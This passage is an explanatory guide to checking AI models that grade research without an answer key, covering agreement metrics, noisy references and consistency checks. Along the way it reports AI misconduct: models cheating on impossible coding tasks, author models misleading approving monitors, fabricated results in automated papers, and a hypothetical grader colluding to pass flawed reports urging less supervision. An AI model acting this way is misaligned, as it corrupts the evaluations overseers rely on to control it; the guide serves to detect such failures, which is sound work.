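# How to check an AI model's grades of research when nobody knows the right answers

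## Why research grades are hard to check

A research grade is a verdict on a piece of research, given as a score, a rank, or a pass or fail. Peer reviewers, examiners and funding panels have long given such grades, and AI models now give them too, sometimes to research that other AI models wrote. The model that gives the grade is the grader, and the model that produced the research is the author model.

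*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical grader, the Automated Reviewer. It is the last stage of The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research from first idea to finished paper. The grader writes five separate reviews, each with a list of strengths and weaknesses and scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. It then acts as a conference's area chair, reading all five reviews and deciding whether to accept or reject the paper.

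Institutions differ in how much they let such verdicts decide. AAAI, a scholarly association that runs one of the large AI conferences, tried AI-assisted reviewing for its 2026 meeting but left every decision to humans, according to its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). Automated research systems let the verdicts decide more. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent accepts, rejects or sends back each research proposal before other agents run the experiments. After repeated failures, the system continues with its best draft, and no person steps in.

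Systems like FARS are attractive because they can produce many papers quickly. In its first public run, FARS produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at a cost of about $1,120 each. Thirteen were about AI safety and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), which was not on the list of topics its developers had given it. Human review was slower. The developers picked 88 volunteer reviewers from 583 applicants, but only 55 delivered any reviews, and after three weeks 26 papers still had none.

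Safety research has already reached the same point. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose 1,601 training methods for reducing faults such as deception and flattery. That was far more than a person could check by rerunning them, so two AI monitors checked them instead. One read each method's code for forbidden shortcuts, the other compared the code with the agent's write-up, and no method received a score without approval. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the project paid human researchers. A lab with thousands of such reports can leave most of them unread or have a model read them.

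### When no one has the answer key

Research grades are hard to check because usually nobody has the ground truth, the correct verdict on each piece of work. Yamada and colleagues used the nearest substitute, the decisions of human conference reviewers, to test the Automated Reviewer, which uses an AI model to grade papers. On papers from 2025, too recent for the model to have seen in training, it scored 66% on balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on papers that humans accepted and papers that humans rejected. Human reviewers, compared with one another in an earlier experiment, also scored 66%. But the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that humans had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. This doesn't show whether those papers were bad, because human panels reject good work too.

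The lack of an answer key is a bigger problem for some kinds of research than for others. In an April 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it.

The easiest kind has a number that should go up. The methods in Chen and colleagues are an example. For each test of, say, deception, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

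(score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

The overall score is the geometric mean of the test scores, so a method gets zero overall if it makes no improvement on even a single test. The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap, and ranking it first didn't require anyone to judge its merits.

The next kind of research is what Carlsmith calls normal science, where people design experiments, argue over what the results mean, and settle the argument with more experiments. Even a project with a numerical score can turn into normal science. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of the model Claude working on how a weak model can usefully train a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two, against 23% for two human researchers. Anthropic then tried the best method on a full-scale commercial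 model and found no statistically significant improvement. Perhaps the method exploited quirks of the small models it was developed on, or perhaps a single trial with simple scoring was too crude to detect a benefit. The 97% result is consistent with both explanations, so deciding between them would take further experiments.

The last kind is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples include a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues to make AI systems safer by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. Models have since become good enough for researchers to test parts of that idea. Research is conceptual, in this sense, if no test is available by the time somebody needs the verdict.

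Carlsmith thinks people have been fairly good at evaluating normal science but bad at evaluating conceptual work, citing the persistent disagreements in philosophy, futurism and politics. Some alignment research is conceptual work. For example, a safety case, the argument that a particular AI system is safe enough to use, may rest on dozens of experiments, but someone still has to judge whether together they show that the system is safe enough.

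### Errors that gather where reviewers miss them

The most detailed case that this will go wrong is *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper sets aside scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and focuses on the risk from models that are not sabotaging anything. It separates crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear, and concentrates on fuzzy tasks where people make systematic errors, not just random ones. One such task is judging how much we can learn about a much larger model from an experiment on a small one.

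The main mechanism is optimisation pressure. Developers train models on human approval, so the training removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. As an invented example, suppose a model's papers contain 50 easy-to-spot errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 hard-to-spot errors, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch half of the total. If training then removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers caught it, the next batch contains 5 easy-to-spot errors and 45 hard-to-spot ones, and the same reviewers catch 9 of the 50, or 18%. The number of errors has halved, but the number reviewers catch has fallen by more than four-fifths, so the research looks far better than it is.

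Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect trouble:

- Models make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model under test that it is being tested.
- Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, which complicates any attempt to combine their findings.
- Large volumes of work push reviewers to hurry.
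- Some future arguments may simply be beyond human readers.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves, for decades before giving it up. In alignment, correction may come too late, because a lab could deploy a dangerous system based on the error before anyone discovers it.

There is only partial evidence that errors in AI research are hidden as well as common. Bowkis and colleagues cite current models' misconduct, including a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. But people caught that cheating, so it is evidence that errors are common, not that they are hidden. The human reviews of FARS come closer. Tang and colleagues gave reviewers each paper's code, logs and raw outputs as well as its text, and the reviewers flagged integrity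 problems in 39 of 140 papers, including fabricated results and methods that were missing from the code. The reviewers were able to find these problems once they had the files, but someone reading only the text would have missed many of them. Reviewers also scored presentation higher than soundness or contribution, which is consistent with the papers looking better than they are.

That last point supports the optimistic argument Carlsmith had made a year earlier, that much alignment research is normal science and people should be about as good at evaluating it as they are at evaluating biology or physics. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the evaluation problem in those fields, and the solutions may carry over to alignment research. The resulting plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the tools for judging conceptual work.

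Another reply, from a commenter on the Institute's LessWrong summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, is that people will know AI-written research is unreliable and discount it. Millions of AI-written papers might then change opinion only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. The result would be lost productivity rather than false confidence, provided readers discount the papers by roughly the right amount. It is hard to know that amount without checking some of the papers.

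Much of the disagreement is about timing. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects errors in physics, and Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual. Normal science earned its good record in fields that had time to correct their mistakes. That record is a reason to trust the eventual verdict on an experimental result, but a much weaker reason to trust this month's verdict that the next model is safe. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* draws the same contrast with research that makes AI more capable, where revenue eventually provides an objective measure and researchers can try again after a failure.

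### Three explanations for the same grades

Suppose an AI model grades 100 reports, all of which conclude that models like it need less supervision, and passes 95 of them. Such reports are sensitive because their conclusions affect how far people trust or restrict these models. There are three explanations for the 95 passes.

The grader may be right that the reports are sound. It may make an honest mistake by missing a flaw that the reports share, perhaps because it learned from the same data as the author model. Or it may be colluding, deliberately giving grades it believes are wrong, to serve an aim it shares with the author model or with other graders. Models can collude without exchanging messages, since two copies of one model could each work out separately that a pass serves the same aim.

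Models can misgrade research by honest mistake. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of models that judge the work of AI research agents, the best overall scores were 45.7% for judging reasoning, 54.5% for judging tool use and 47.5% for judging report quality. An automated reviewer gave the FARS papers a mean score of 5.00 out of 10, while the human mean was 3.23. Neither result suggests that the models misgraded on purpose.

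Collusion is a more specific charge than misconduct because it requires the grader to take part. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating, and in eight of those the author model tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Those eight cases were not collusion, since the author model was working against its grader. As of April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that models were scheming at all, but noted that sabotage targets the places where safety work is weakest, so a missed case does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

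More than one of these explanations can apply to the same grader. It could be accurate on routine reports, mistaken on difficult ones and dishonest on the few that could affect how it is treated. High average accuracy would then be weak evidence that the most important grades are right.

### Why a weaker model cannot simply mark the grades

People who plan for dishonest models divide models into trusted and untrusted. A model is trusted if people are confident it isn't working against them, usually because it is too weak to do so effectively. An untrusted model is capable enough to be useful, but nobody has established that it is honest. The graders that labs would most like to use are untrusted, and the obvious remedy is to have a trusted model check their grades.

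Grading takes competence. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) compared how well models solve problems with how well they tell good answers from bad. One model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, solved 73% of a set of hard science questions and scored 0.76 at telling the answers apart, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing. On a set of mathematics problems, it solved 8% and scored 0.31, which is no better than guessing. Both results come from the same model, so a general difference between models can't explain the drop.

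*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) supports this. It tested 48 pairs of models in which one reviewed the other's answers. In mathematics and general knowledge, when the weaker model was the reviewer, every extra 10 points of difference in accuracy between the two lowered the gain over the stronger model alone by about 1.5 points. Arithmetic explains part of the difficulty. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share δ of the questions, and the stronger model's accuracy is higher by γ, then the weaker model is right where the stronger is wrong on a share (δ − γ)/2. With δ at 30% and γ at 20 points, that is 5 questions in 100. The weaker model has to recognise those five and overrule the stronger model on them, without overruling it on the 25 where only the stronger model is right.

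Both experiments used questions with known answers. Some faults in research take less skill to find than the research took to produce. A trusted model can check that a summary's figures match those in a table, or that a cited paper exists, but it is much less likely to notice that an elaborate experiment measured the wrong thing.

Neither the grader's word nor a weaker model's opinion of it is enough, and studying the grader's answers more closely will not solve the problem. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if an evaluator cannot tell two cases apart, and no single response is correct for both, it must get at least one of them wrong. Suppose that in one case the reports are sound and an honest grader passes them, while in the other they are flawed and a colluding grader passes them with the same scores and reasons. Any rule that looks only at the grader's answers gives the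 same result in both cases. The paper adds that a model able to tell two cases apart may decline to do so, so a capable grader's failure to mention a flaw does not prove that it missed the flaw.

Telling the two cases apart requires information beyond the grader's own answers. That information can come from a flaw that someone planted in a report beforehand, an expert's own reading, a rerun of the experiment, or what happens later in the world. The outside information a check uses limits what it can reveal.

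## Decide what the grade should predict and how to score it

If a grader gives a report 7 out of 10 for quality, nothing that happens later can prove the grade wrong. Anyone who wants to check a grader therefore has to decide first what its grades should predict. Four predictions cover most of what people want from a grade:

- The result will replicate, meaning that someone who repeats the study will get the same finding.
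- The argument has no fatal flaw, meaning no error big enough to overturn the conclusion.
- Experts will prefer this proposal to a rival one.
- Other researchers will build on the work.

Each of these still needs a precise definition. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) count a replication as successful if the new result is statistically significant and points in the same direction as the original. By that standard, they estimate that an experimental economics finding that just reaches the usual significance threshold has about a one-in-four chance of replicating in a study of the same size. A larger study would have a better chance, so a grader's prediction that a finding will replicate could be right or wrong depending on how many participants the replicators recruit.

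The prediction to test depends on the decision the grade will inform. A lab deciding whether to relax a safeguard because of a report mostly needs to know whether the report has a fatal flaw, and hardly needs to know whether anyone will cite it.

### Success at one prediction may not carry over

A grader can do well at one of these predictions and badly at another. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers from 2024 finance conferences, then checked which ones the top three finance journals published within two years (18 of the 276 in the main analysis). GPT-4o's scores for correctness and clear writing predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not, even with a guide to refereeing that stresses importance. GPT-5 showed a similar split. GPT-4o's overall score predicted publication less well than its correctness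 score alone, because it mixed informative scores with uninformative ones. A lab that wants to know whether reports are sound should therefore ask for a soundness grade rather than infer soundness from an overall grade.

The study included only 18 published papers, though, so the significance scores may still carry some information. The 95% interval around GPT-5's estimate runs from slightly below zero to about twice the effect of GPT-4o's overall score. Publication is also an indirect test of correctness, because journals sometimes publish mistakes and often reject sound papers as unimportant.

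*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) found a sharper contrast using research ideas written by AI. The system that wrote them could only search papers from before June 2023, and Jiang scored each idea by the citations and venues of similar papers that appeared over the next 30 months. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged the ideas without seeing those papers. Its feasibility ratings had a correlation of +0.25 with later impact, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Its novelty ratings had a correlation of −0.29, so the ideas it rated more original tended to do worse. Part of this may come from the scoring, which gives zero to an original idea that nobody pursued. Even so, the novelty ratings would have been a bad way to pick ideas that others would soon develop.

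### A better review can still carry a wrong grade

Even if experts prefer an AI's reviews, its grades may be wrong. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to comment on drafts before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews, and GPT-5.5 judged which review in each pair was better. According to Times Higher Education, GPT-5.5 rated the AI review better overall in every pair.

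In the much smaller human check, three former journal editors looked at ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. That fits 26 out of 30 verdicts, but those verdicts would concern only ten papers, so they would not be 30 independent tests.

The experiment didn't compare grades, so a bigger sample wouldn't show whether AI grades are correct. RapidPeer tells its reviewers to help the author revise and not to focus on whether the paper meets a standard. The most relevant finding is that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. This is some evidence that individual criticisms in AI reviews are reliable. But a reviewer can make a dozen correct criticisms of a paper, miss the one flaw that should fail it, and recommend a pass.

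Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges saw the reviews without the papers, so they may have preferred the AI reviews for their form rather than their substance. King and Worthington tried to address this by rewriting human reviews in the AI's style and by checking the claims in each review against the manuscript, and report that the AI still won. Those checks make the preference more credible, but it still doesn't measure how often a grader passes bad research.

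### Agreement, and agreement by chance

To measure that, someone has to compare grades with correct verdicts. Imagine 1,000 reports, of which 400 are sound and 600 are flawed, and a grader that gives these grades:

| | Sound | Flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| Failed | 40 | 480 | 520 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of grades that match the correct verdict. Here it is (360 + 480) / 1,000, or 84%. Most of the reports are flawed, so a grader that failed every one without reading it would still reach 60%, which makes 84% less impressive than it sounds.

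Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with p_e, the agreement that would arise if the grader handed out the same number of passes and fails at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The grader passes 48% of reports, and 40% of reports are sound. If it assigned passes at random at the same rate, it would pass a sound report in 0.48 × 0.40 = 19.2% of cases and fail a flawed one in 0.52 × 0.60 = 31.2%. Adding these gives the agreement expected by chance, p_e = 50.4%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0, the score of the grader that fails everything, means agreement no better than chance.

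Kappa, however, doesn't distinguish a false pass (flawed research marked as sound) from a false fail (sound research marked as flawed). Suppose a second grader passes 240 of the sound reports and none of the flawed ones. Like the first grader, it makes 160 mistakes, so its raw agreement is also 84%. Its kappa is 0.64, slightly lower than the first grader's, even though it never passes a flawed report. For safety research, a false pass will often do far more harm than a false fail, so it makes sense to report the two rates separately. The first grader passes 20% of flawed reports and fails 10% of sound ones. A quarter of the reports it passes are flawed, which matters to a reader who sees only those reports.

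A grader can look much better on raw agreement than on kappa. *Reliability without Validity*, a June 2026 audit by Norman, Rivera and Hughes, tested 21 AI models as judges of other models' answers. One test used MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairs of answers for which human experts had picked the better answer or called a tie. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, but it was only 0.51, even though the model agreed with the experts 85% of the time.

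Chance agreement can explain only part of the gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) are equally common, chance agreement is one in three, and 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78. In the audit, the typical kappa at that level of agreement is near 0.48. The rest of the gap probably comes from pairs that the experts called ties, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa appears to include. A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to agreement on roughly 65% of all pairs. An agreement figure for research grades could mislead in the same way if it left out borderline reports, which are the ones people most need help with.

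The gap was smaller on the audit's other two tests, averaging 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Model rankings also depended on the test. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the top two places on both. All of these were general tasks, so the exact gaps may not hold for research grades. The audit separately measured whether a judge repeats its own verdicts, which is different from whether it agrees with experts.

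### Getting the order right, and getting the numbers right

Many graders give scores, and a lab may only want to know which reports to read first. Rank correlation measures how well the grader orders the reports. The usual version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of reports and d is the difference between a report's place in the grader's ranking and its place in the reference ranking. (This form assumes no ties.) With five reports, swapping the top two gives 0.9, while swapping the best and the worst gives −0.6.

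Rank correlation measures the order of the scores, not how high they are. A grader that gives every report two points too many can still have a perfect rank correlation, but it will pass too many reports. In the study by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the finance papers an average of 81.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 2.4. A pass mark of 75 would have passed nearly all of them, although the small differences between scores helped predict which ones the journals would publish.

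Bringing a model's average score closer to the human average doesn't necessarily improve its ranking of papers. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) tried different instructions on 7,083 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Telling the model to score lower and giving it past scores for reference brought its average closest to the human average but made its ranking worse. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), which covers 300 later ICLR submissions, warns that a model's ability to tell accepted papers from rejected ones isn't evidence that its ranking captures finer differences.

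Some graders give probabilities, such as an 80% chance that a result will replicate. Such a grader is calibrated if about 80% of the results it rates at 80% do replicate. Calibration is easy to achieve. As Vu and Faridani point out, if 30% of studies replicate, a forecaster who says 30% for every study is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell which ones will replicate.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average of (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 if the study replicates and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Forecasting 50% for every study scores 0.25. On 70 studies that researchers had tried to replicate, a forecast that Vu and Faridani built from the original studies' statistics scored 0.216, and markets in which academics bet on the results scored 0.220. Both did slightly better than a constant 50% forecast.

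*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to predict how 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the outcomes (R² = 0.49). GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, so its average is a poor guide to how it would do on a new kind of task.

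Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated the size of changes. When a change moved the score by one unit, Opus 5.5 predicted about 0.61 units on average. But someone using the predictions needs to know how large the real change usually is for a given prediction. Dividing the R² of 0.49 by the slope of 0.61 gives about 0.8, so when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one unit, the real change averaged about 0.8 units. By this measure, the model was somewhat overconfident. Both descriptions are correct, because imperfect predictions look too small when cases are grouped by the real change, even if they are too large when cases are grouped by the prediction.

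### When the reference is noisy

All of these measures compare grades with a reference, which for research is usually a human verdict. Human verdicts contain errors, so even a perfect grader would sometimes disagree with them and score below 100%.

*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes research proposals. Two experts rated 50 proposals, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with each other. The best three AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two experts. Liu and colleagues conclude that the judges are a reasonable stand-in for experts, since they agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other.

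That comparison flatters the judges, because the average of two experts is less noisy than either expert alone. Suppose each expert's rating is a shared view of the proposal plus a random error of the same typical size. Then:

1. The shared view accounts for 56% of the variation in one expert's ratings.
2. Averaging two experts cancels some of the error, which raises this share to 2 × 0.56 / (1 + 0.56), or about 72%.
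3. A perfect judge, whose ratings match the shared view exactly, would have a correlation with the average equal to the square root of 0.72, or about 0.85.

So the ceiling is about 0.85. A third expert as good as the first two would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average. The AI judges fall a little short of a third expert and well short of the ceiling. These figures are rough because, with 50 proposals, the true correlation between the experts could plausibly be from about 0.33 to 0.73, which would put the ceiling between about 0.7 and 0.9.

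The calculation also assumes that the experts' errors are independent. If both experts overrate confident writing, that error becomes part of their shared view, and a judge that makes the same error gets closer to the ceiling.

Reviewers at large conferences agree much less than these two experts did. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 across 112,180 pairs of human reviews at ICLR 2026. By the same reasoning, a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of only about 0.42 with those of a single reviewer. In a sample of 60 papers, GPT-5.1 had a correlation of 0.26 with human reviewers, who had a correlation of only 0.14 with each other. The sample is small, and the two correlations are too noisy and too close together to show that the model is the better reviewer.

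A fairer test puts a human and the model through the same comparison. *Style over Substance?* (2026) holds out one reviewer of each paper and measures how close that reviewer's score and the model's are to the average of the remaining reviewers' scores. Over 504 ICLR papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 on this measure and the held-out humans scored 0.835, where 1 is a perfect match. But a model could do well on this measure by giving every paper a middling score, which would avoid large misses without telling good papers from bad. The same study also tested whether Claude's scores separated accepted papers from rejected ones. Claude scored 0.71, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

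### Two graders with the same totals

Even a perfect reference can hide the most serious problem if people look only at totals. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 are sensitive reports about models like the grader, and that 30 of those 50 are flawed. An honest grader and a colluding one could both produce the totals in the earlier table:

| | Honest grader | Colluding grader |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed sensitive reports passed | 6 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
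| Other flawed reports passed | 114 of 570 | 90 of 570 |
| All flawed reports passed | 120 of 600 | 120 of 600 |
| Sound reports passed | 360 of 400 | 360 of 400 |

Both graders have 84% agreement, a kappa of 0.68 and the same overall rates of false passes and false fails. On ordinary reports, the colluding grader passes 16% of the flawed ones and the honest grader passes 20%, so a lab that used ordinary reports to choose between them would choose the colluding grader.

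Scoring the sensitive reports separately shows the difference between the two graders, since the false pass rate on those reports is 20% for one and 100% for the other. It doesn't show whether the cause is collusion or an honest mistake. It also requires correct verdicts on the sensitive reports, and a small random sample of the 1,000 would include few of them.

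## Ask the same question in different ways

A lab can start checking a grader before it has any reference verdicts by asking for the same grade in two different ways and comparing the answers. If a report passes, but fails after someone rewords two paragraphs without changing their meaning, one of those grades is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Researchers call this a consistency check. Software engineers use the same idea, called metamorphic testing, to test whether a logical relation holds across several runs of a program. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied it in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to AI models whose answers people cannot judge. Each of their rules has the form "if some inputs are related by P, the correct answers must be related by Q." In chess, P might be that one position is the mirror image of another, and Q that both give the same chance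 of winning. If a model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

The main test case was Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns cannot change who is winning, but it changed the engine's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. An evolutionary search for positions that provoke inconsistency found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did, so checking randomly chosen reports may miss many of a grader's inconsistencies.

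When grades are pass or fail, you can calculate a minimum error rate from how often the grader changes its verdict. If two versions of a report deserve the same verdict and the grader passes only one, exactly one of the two grades is wrong. So a grader that changes its verdict on 12% of reports is wrong in at least 6% of the grades it gave in the test. The error rate could be much higher, because both grades could be wrong on every report where they agree.

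Eight checks suit research grades:

| Check | What must stay fixed | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | Everything, including model version and settings | The grade is partly random |
| Swap the order of two papers | Both papers and the question | The grader favours a position |
| Paraphrase | Every claim, number and caveat | Wording affects the grade |
| Translate | The meaning, including technical terms | Language affects the grade, or the translation is faulty |
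| Compare scores with head-to-head choices | The papers and the quality in question | A score or a choice is wrong |
| Test for cycles | The quality in question | No ranking fits the grader's choices |
| Remove or change the stated author | Every other word | The grader responds to who did the work |
| Reverse the reported result | The question, method, sample and analysis | The grader responds to the conclusion |

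None of these checks costs much. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23,652 AI reviews of conference papers cost about $1,380, or under 6 cents each. At that rate, grading 100 reports ten times each would cost about $60, though larger models that reason at length would cost more.

### Start by changing nothing

Sending the grader the same request several times shows how much a grade varies by chance. All the other checks depend on this baseline, because a grade that changed after a paraphrase might have changed anyway. Each repeat should use a new session, so that the grader can't see its earlier answer, and caching should be off, so that the software can't return a stored one.

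In *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues at the University of Auckland ran this check on 200 ICLR papers. AI models reviewed each paper ten times under identical conditions, according to *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), a news report on the study. GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent, giving the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. (The report's headline is wrong, because 56.5% is the share of papers whose scores didn't drift.) GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, scores for between 91.5% and 100% of papers stayed within one point across all ten reviews.

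Stability figures are comparable only if they come from the same number of repeats, because more repeats make a perfect match less likely. If each run gave a paper its usual score 94.5% of the time, any two runs would agree on about 90% of papers, but ten runs would all agree on only about 57%.

Consistency figures also depend on which decision people look at. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, two graders each marked 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time to 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 to 57.7%. Opus was slightly more consistent on the individual items of the marking scheme, but its inconsistent marks fell more often on the items that decided whether a submission passed. Astra also had perfect agreement at the second of three cumulative hurdles, but only because it never passed any submission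 there.

The repeat has to use the same version of the model. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review submissions to ICLR 2027. Rerunning the same version moved at most five of about two dozen papers across the line between rejection and acceptance. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 moved 95 of 183 papers from acceptance to rejection and none the other way. One of the two versions must be wrong about each of those 95 papers, so at least 26% of their 366 verdicts are wrong, whatever the right verdicts are.

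Better instructions didn't close this gap. When Guo told both versions to accept roughly the top 30% of papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The two versions agreed much more on rankings than on verdicts, with a correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of another 57 papers. So a lab that upgrades its grader needs to run the checks again and set a new pass mark, even if the new version ranks reports in much the same order.

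### Change the order or the form of the question

To test for order effects, the lab asks which of two papers is better, then asks again in a new session with the papers swapped. The same paper should win both times. Norman and colleagues included this test in their audit of 21 AI judges. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in a given position. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the audit, 0.992 out of 1, but a position bias of 0.192, meaning the answer in one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, since one that always chose the first answer would repeat itself perfectly.

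An average can hide order effects, too. If a grader picks whichever paper comes first in ten pairs and whichever comes second in ten others, its average position bias is zero, even though order decided all 20 pairs. Counting the pairs where the grader's choice flips when the order is swapped avoids this problem. The median judge in the audit flipped on 9% of pairs in MT-Bench and on 17% in the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B went from 8% to 25%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder set. A lab should therefore test graders on reports as difficult as the ones it needs to grade. It should also test with the settings it plans to use, since Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning and the results might differ with it on.

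You can also compare a grader's scores with its head-to-head choices. A grader that gives one report 8 and another 6 should choose the first when given both. If it doesn't, a score or the choice is wrong, unless the two requests asked about different qualities. A one-point gap proves little when the grader's scores for the same report also differ by a point across repeats of the same request.

*From Replication to Redesign*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, explores comparing papers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. Comparisons are most useful when scores are close together. In Guo's main sample, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of 24 papers a 2 on a four-point scale, so their scores provide almost no basis for choosing the better paper in a pair.

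The two questions need separate sessions. Guo asked models to rate each paper and then, with the review still in view, to give the paper's percentile among all submissions. For each of twelve models, a single percentile cut-off separated every paper rated 3 from every paper rated 2, but the models could have fitted the percentiles to their reviews. When Guo asked Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 for a percentile in a fresh session, the new percentiles correlated with the old ones at 0.78 and 0.90 respectively.

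Another check is to have the grader compare three papers in pairs. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, its choices form a cycle. No ranking fits all three choices, so at least one is wrong. Three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a grader that chose by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Ten papers make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and about 30 of those sets would be cycles if the grader chose by coin toss.

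The criterion needs to stay the same across comparisons. A grader that judges one pair on rigour and the next on originality can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without misjudging any pair. Presentation order can also cause a cycle. A grader that always picks the first paper produces one if the pairs are presented as A–B, B–C, C–A, but not if they are presented as A–B, B–C, A–C. Asking about every pair in both orders shows whether the problem is a shifting criterion or a bias towards one position.

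### Change the wording or the language

A paraphrase should change the words but not the content. This is hard because small edits can change a claim, as when "may reduce deception" becomes "reduces deception". *Style over Substance?* is a careful example. One model, Claude Opus 5, rewrote all 504 papers, and the researchers measured how close each rewrite stayed to the original in meaning and vocabulary, since altered content could also change the score. They also had each AI reviewer grade ten papers ten times to see how much scores could change by chance.

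According to Guo's summary of that work, confident phrasing raises AI reviewers' scores. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, found that AI reviewers penalise cautious writing. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that just asking a model to rewrite a paper could raise the paper's scores significantly. An author model trained on such grades would learn to sound confident, which is a bad habit in safety research.

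Admitting a weakness seems to lower a paper's grade less than sounding hesitant does. Guo deleted the statements of limitations and negative results from 21 papers. Compared with deleting the same amount of background text from the same papers, this lowered their percentiles by 1.1 points with the GPT models and 1.4 with Opus 5.5. Both intervals include zero, so there was no clear gain from leaving limitations out.

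Translating a paper changes its wording more than paraphrasing does, but if the grade changes, the reason is harder to identify. The grader may be weaker in the second language, or the translator may have lost a technical distinction. A second translator can turn the text back into English so that the grader can grade that version too. If it gets the original grade, the translation probably preserved the content, and the change of language is the more likely cause.

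### Change the author, then the result

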